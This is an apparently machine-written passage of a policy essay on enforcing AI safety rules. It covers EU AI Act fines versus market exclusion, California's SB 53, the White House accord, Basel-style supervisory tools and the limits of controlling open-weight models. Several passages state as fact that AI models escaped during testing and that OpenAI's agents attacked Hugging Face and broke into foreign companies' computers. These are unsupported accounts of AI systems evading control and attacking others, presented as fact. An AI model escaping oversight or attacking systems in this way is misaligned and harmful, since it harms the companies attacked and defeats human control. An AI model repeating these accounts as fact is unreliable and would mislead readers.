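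The law may not cover these incidents, because they happened during tests. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the law doesn't require a developer to prevent a model from escaping during testing.

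OpenAI and Anthropic also have the two best grades in the AI Safety Index, so the most pointed questions have gone to the leaders. This makes sense if their models did the most damage. But a regulator that reacts mainly to reported incidents will put the most pressure on companies that look for and disclose them, and less on a laggard that may have nothing to report because it doesn't monitor its agents.

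The EU finds it easier to act when a breach is easy to prove. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the same day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such apps, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. An official can establish in minutes that an app makes these images, but would need much longer to prove that a developer had tested too little for biological risks.

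### A fine or a closed market?

Exclusion from the European market would usually cost a large developer far more than a fine. Take a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, and assume that 20% of its sales are in the EU:

| Penalty | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million |
| One year's lost sales in the EU | 20% × $20 billion | $4 billion |
| One year's lost earnings, if serving those customers costs half of what they pay | 50% × $4 billion | $2 billion |

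The maximum fine equals about eight weeks of European sales. Exclusion also lasts until the developer complies, whereas a fine applies once per infringement.

Suppose meeting the standard would cost this developer $1 billion, perhaps because it must delay a model for more testing. It would rather pay the maximum fine than comply, even if the fine were certain. But it would comply to avoid a year's exclusion if it thought the chance of exclusion was more than 50%. A grey-listed government makes the same comparison between the cost of reform and the losses it expects.

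The developer may well think the chance is lower, because its European customers would ask the Commission not to cut them off. They pay $4 billion a year for its products, which are worth at least that much to them. A threat to keep only the newest model out of Europe would be more believable. If that model brings in a quarter of European sales, excluding it would cost the developer $500 million a year in earnings. That is less than the maximum fine at first, but the loss would grow as customers came to prefer newer models from its rivals.

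Neither penalty has much effect on a developer that sells little in Europe. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion and 1% of its sales there would lose only $200 million a year. The fine's upper limit is never below €15 million, but this minimum matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover, if the EU could collect the fine.

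Schwab and colleagues describe two views on whether European pressure makes models safer elsewhere. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write fuller documents for Europe. The other is that most of the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so following them worldwide is cheaper than building a separate European version. The second view seems right for safety tests and protection against theft, because a developer that does these properly for Europe has done them for everyone. It is less convincing for incident reports, which a developer can choose to send only to the governments that require them.

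### American states and the White House accord

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, give reasons for any substantial change to it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law.

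The fines are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount the developer in the example earns in about 26 minutes. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer is more likely to worry about what a lawsuit would reveal or what other claims might follow. California has already sued OpenAI, and Virkkunen said that several states were investigating.

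These laws also let a developer write much of its own standard. Under SB 53, a company that follows a weak published framework is safer from a fine than one that breaks a strict one. The duty to explain changes would have made it harder for xAI to drop its limits on hacking tests without comment in 2025, but it could still have dropped them.

The federal government has so far preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The six companies that signed it, including xAI's owner, SpaceX, promised to use an outside auditor, to have internal controls and a team to check that they work, and to have a board committee review the audits and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's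 AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and that they would "aim to" hold the first board review by then (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Outsiders could easily check whether each company has named an auditor. If five have and one hasn't, it will be clear which company is lagging, but nobody has said what would happen to it.

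The government can choose to use stronger powers. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts. The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that the administration also controlled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and at one point restricted it to American nationals. The administration restricted Mythos because the model was powerful, not because Anthropic's safeguards were worse than its peers', but it could presumably restrict a careless developer's model in the same way.

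### Basel's tools for AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, takes six tools from bank regulation and proposes an AI version of each. His scheme covers the models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than those they sell. He doesn't sort the tools by whether they deal with laggards or with risks that the whole industry shares, but most of them lean one way:

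| Tool in banking | Mehta's version for AI | Mainly deals with |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, audits and access controls for riskier models | Laggards |
| Public disclosure | Developers publish their computing use, test results and number of incidents | Laggards |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for developers whose failure would do the most damage | Whole sector |
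| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly across the industry | Whole sector |
| Plans for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model | Whole sector |
| Supervisors with technical expertise | A government unit that can check developers' claims | Both |

The first tool depends on measurements. One of Mehta's counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers with good access:

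testing score = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Full access to the model's internal workings has a weight of 1, while access limited to sending it questions has a weight of 0.2. Suppose independent testers, with an independence weight of 1, spend 500 hours on one developer's model with full access and 2,000 hours on another's by sending it questions. The first developer scores 500 and the second scores 400, so the second would have to apply stricter controls despite having four times as many hours of testing. Mehta says the weights are only placeholders, and a regulator would have to settle them before it could penalise anyone for a low score.

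Pressure on laggards does little about the risks in the table's "whole sector" rows. Suppose all the leading developers' models share a weakness, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards also defeats the others'. A ranking of developers would not reveal this, because it shows only how they differ. Even if the worst developer caught up with the rest, every model would still have the weakness. Mehta proposes a government office that would collect reports from all the developers and look for problems that appear in more than one place.

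His scheme would be less useful against a developer that refuses to take part. He would start it as a voluntary pilot, assumes that the major developers will comply with whatever rules follow, and leaves those that won't for future work. For countries, he suggests a public table of progress like the Basel Committee's, and a link to export controls. The Basel Committee's table has not made the United States adopt the committee's final rules on time, so most of the pressure would probably have to come from the export controls.

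Mehta also points out that AI has no equivalent of the lenders and investors who constantly reassess a bank's risk. The FATF can leave most of the punishment to banks because they react to its list. An AI regulator that published a bad rating might have to impose the penalty itself.

### Can a penalty arrive in time?

The FATF grey-listed South Africa 20 months after discussing the country's evaluation. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities move in cycles of weeks to quarters, so a developer could release several models before a process as slow as the FATF's reached a verdict on the first.

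The EU has been faster in some respects, sending its first requests within four weeks of gaining its powers. But OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in November the Commission was still asking how many such incidents there had been.

A slow review does less harm if the developer has to wait for approval. Under the American law of 1991, a slow review cost the foreign bank money but did not expose American depositors to that bank. A government could likewise forbid developers to release a frontier model without permission. But careful developers would have to wait too. Even the Federal Reserve's faster reviews took most of a year, and a new AI model might be out of date by then.

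A quicker rule would let a developer release a model as soon as it had published its test results and an independent report, and reserve the long review for developers that hadn't. Mehta suggests something similar for controls inside companies. These controls would normally depend on slower measurements, but tighten immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold announced in advance.

Speed also matters less when the target is a country. A regulator's powers and staff don't change with every new model, so a certificate could reasonably last a year or two. The standards behind it would need updating more often.

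### Governments that protect their developers

A home government can retaliate against a country that penalises one of its companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. If the Commission expected American tariffs to cost European exporters $10 billion a year, it might hesitate to exclude a developer even after a serious failure.

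Still, the EU doesn't need American consent to act in its own market, whereas a body that decided by consensus, as the FATF does, would give the developer's home government a veto. Penalising a company for breaking a published rule is also less provocative than declaring that its government can't regulate.

The home government may not be united either. The White House favours self-policing, but California is suing OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry. A government would also find it harder to defend a developer whose model had broken into foreign companies' computers than one that had filed its paperwork late.

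Several markets acting together would be harder to punish than the EU alone, just as Britain and the United States had more influence over Japanese banks together than either had separately. But the other governments would first need enforceable laws, and most of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied have no such laws for model developers.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run a copy. The EU can order a developer to stop distributing the weights, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the built-in safeguards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and finds none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

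Later action can still help. Ansari notes that controls outside the model can survive retraining, and a cloud provider can refuse to run a banned model even if a user has modified it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people who want to use one have to rent it. But such refusals stop casual users better than determined ones, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy and a few weeks on suitable machines.

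So the check has to come before the weights are public. Arab48 reports that an open licence does not exempt the developer of a highly capable model from the EU's safety duties. Stan says the Commission may evaluate a model before release, but the official quoted in Punto Informatico said the rules don't apply during testing. If the Commission has to wait until the model is on the market, it's unclear how it would stop a first release. A fine afterwards could deter the next release, but only if the developer has enough money in Europe for the fine to matter.

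Pressure on the home government could be most useful when a developer gives its model's weights away. A Chinese developer that does this may have few European sales to lose, but the Chinese government can tell it not to publish the weights until it has tested the model for specific dangers. The United States could offer more chip licences if China imposed that rule. Both governments would have reason to agree, because a terrorist could use the published weights against either of them.
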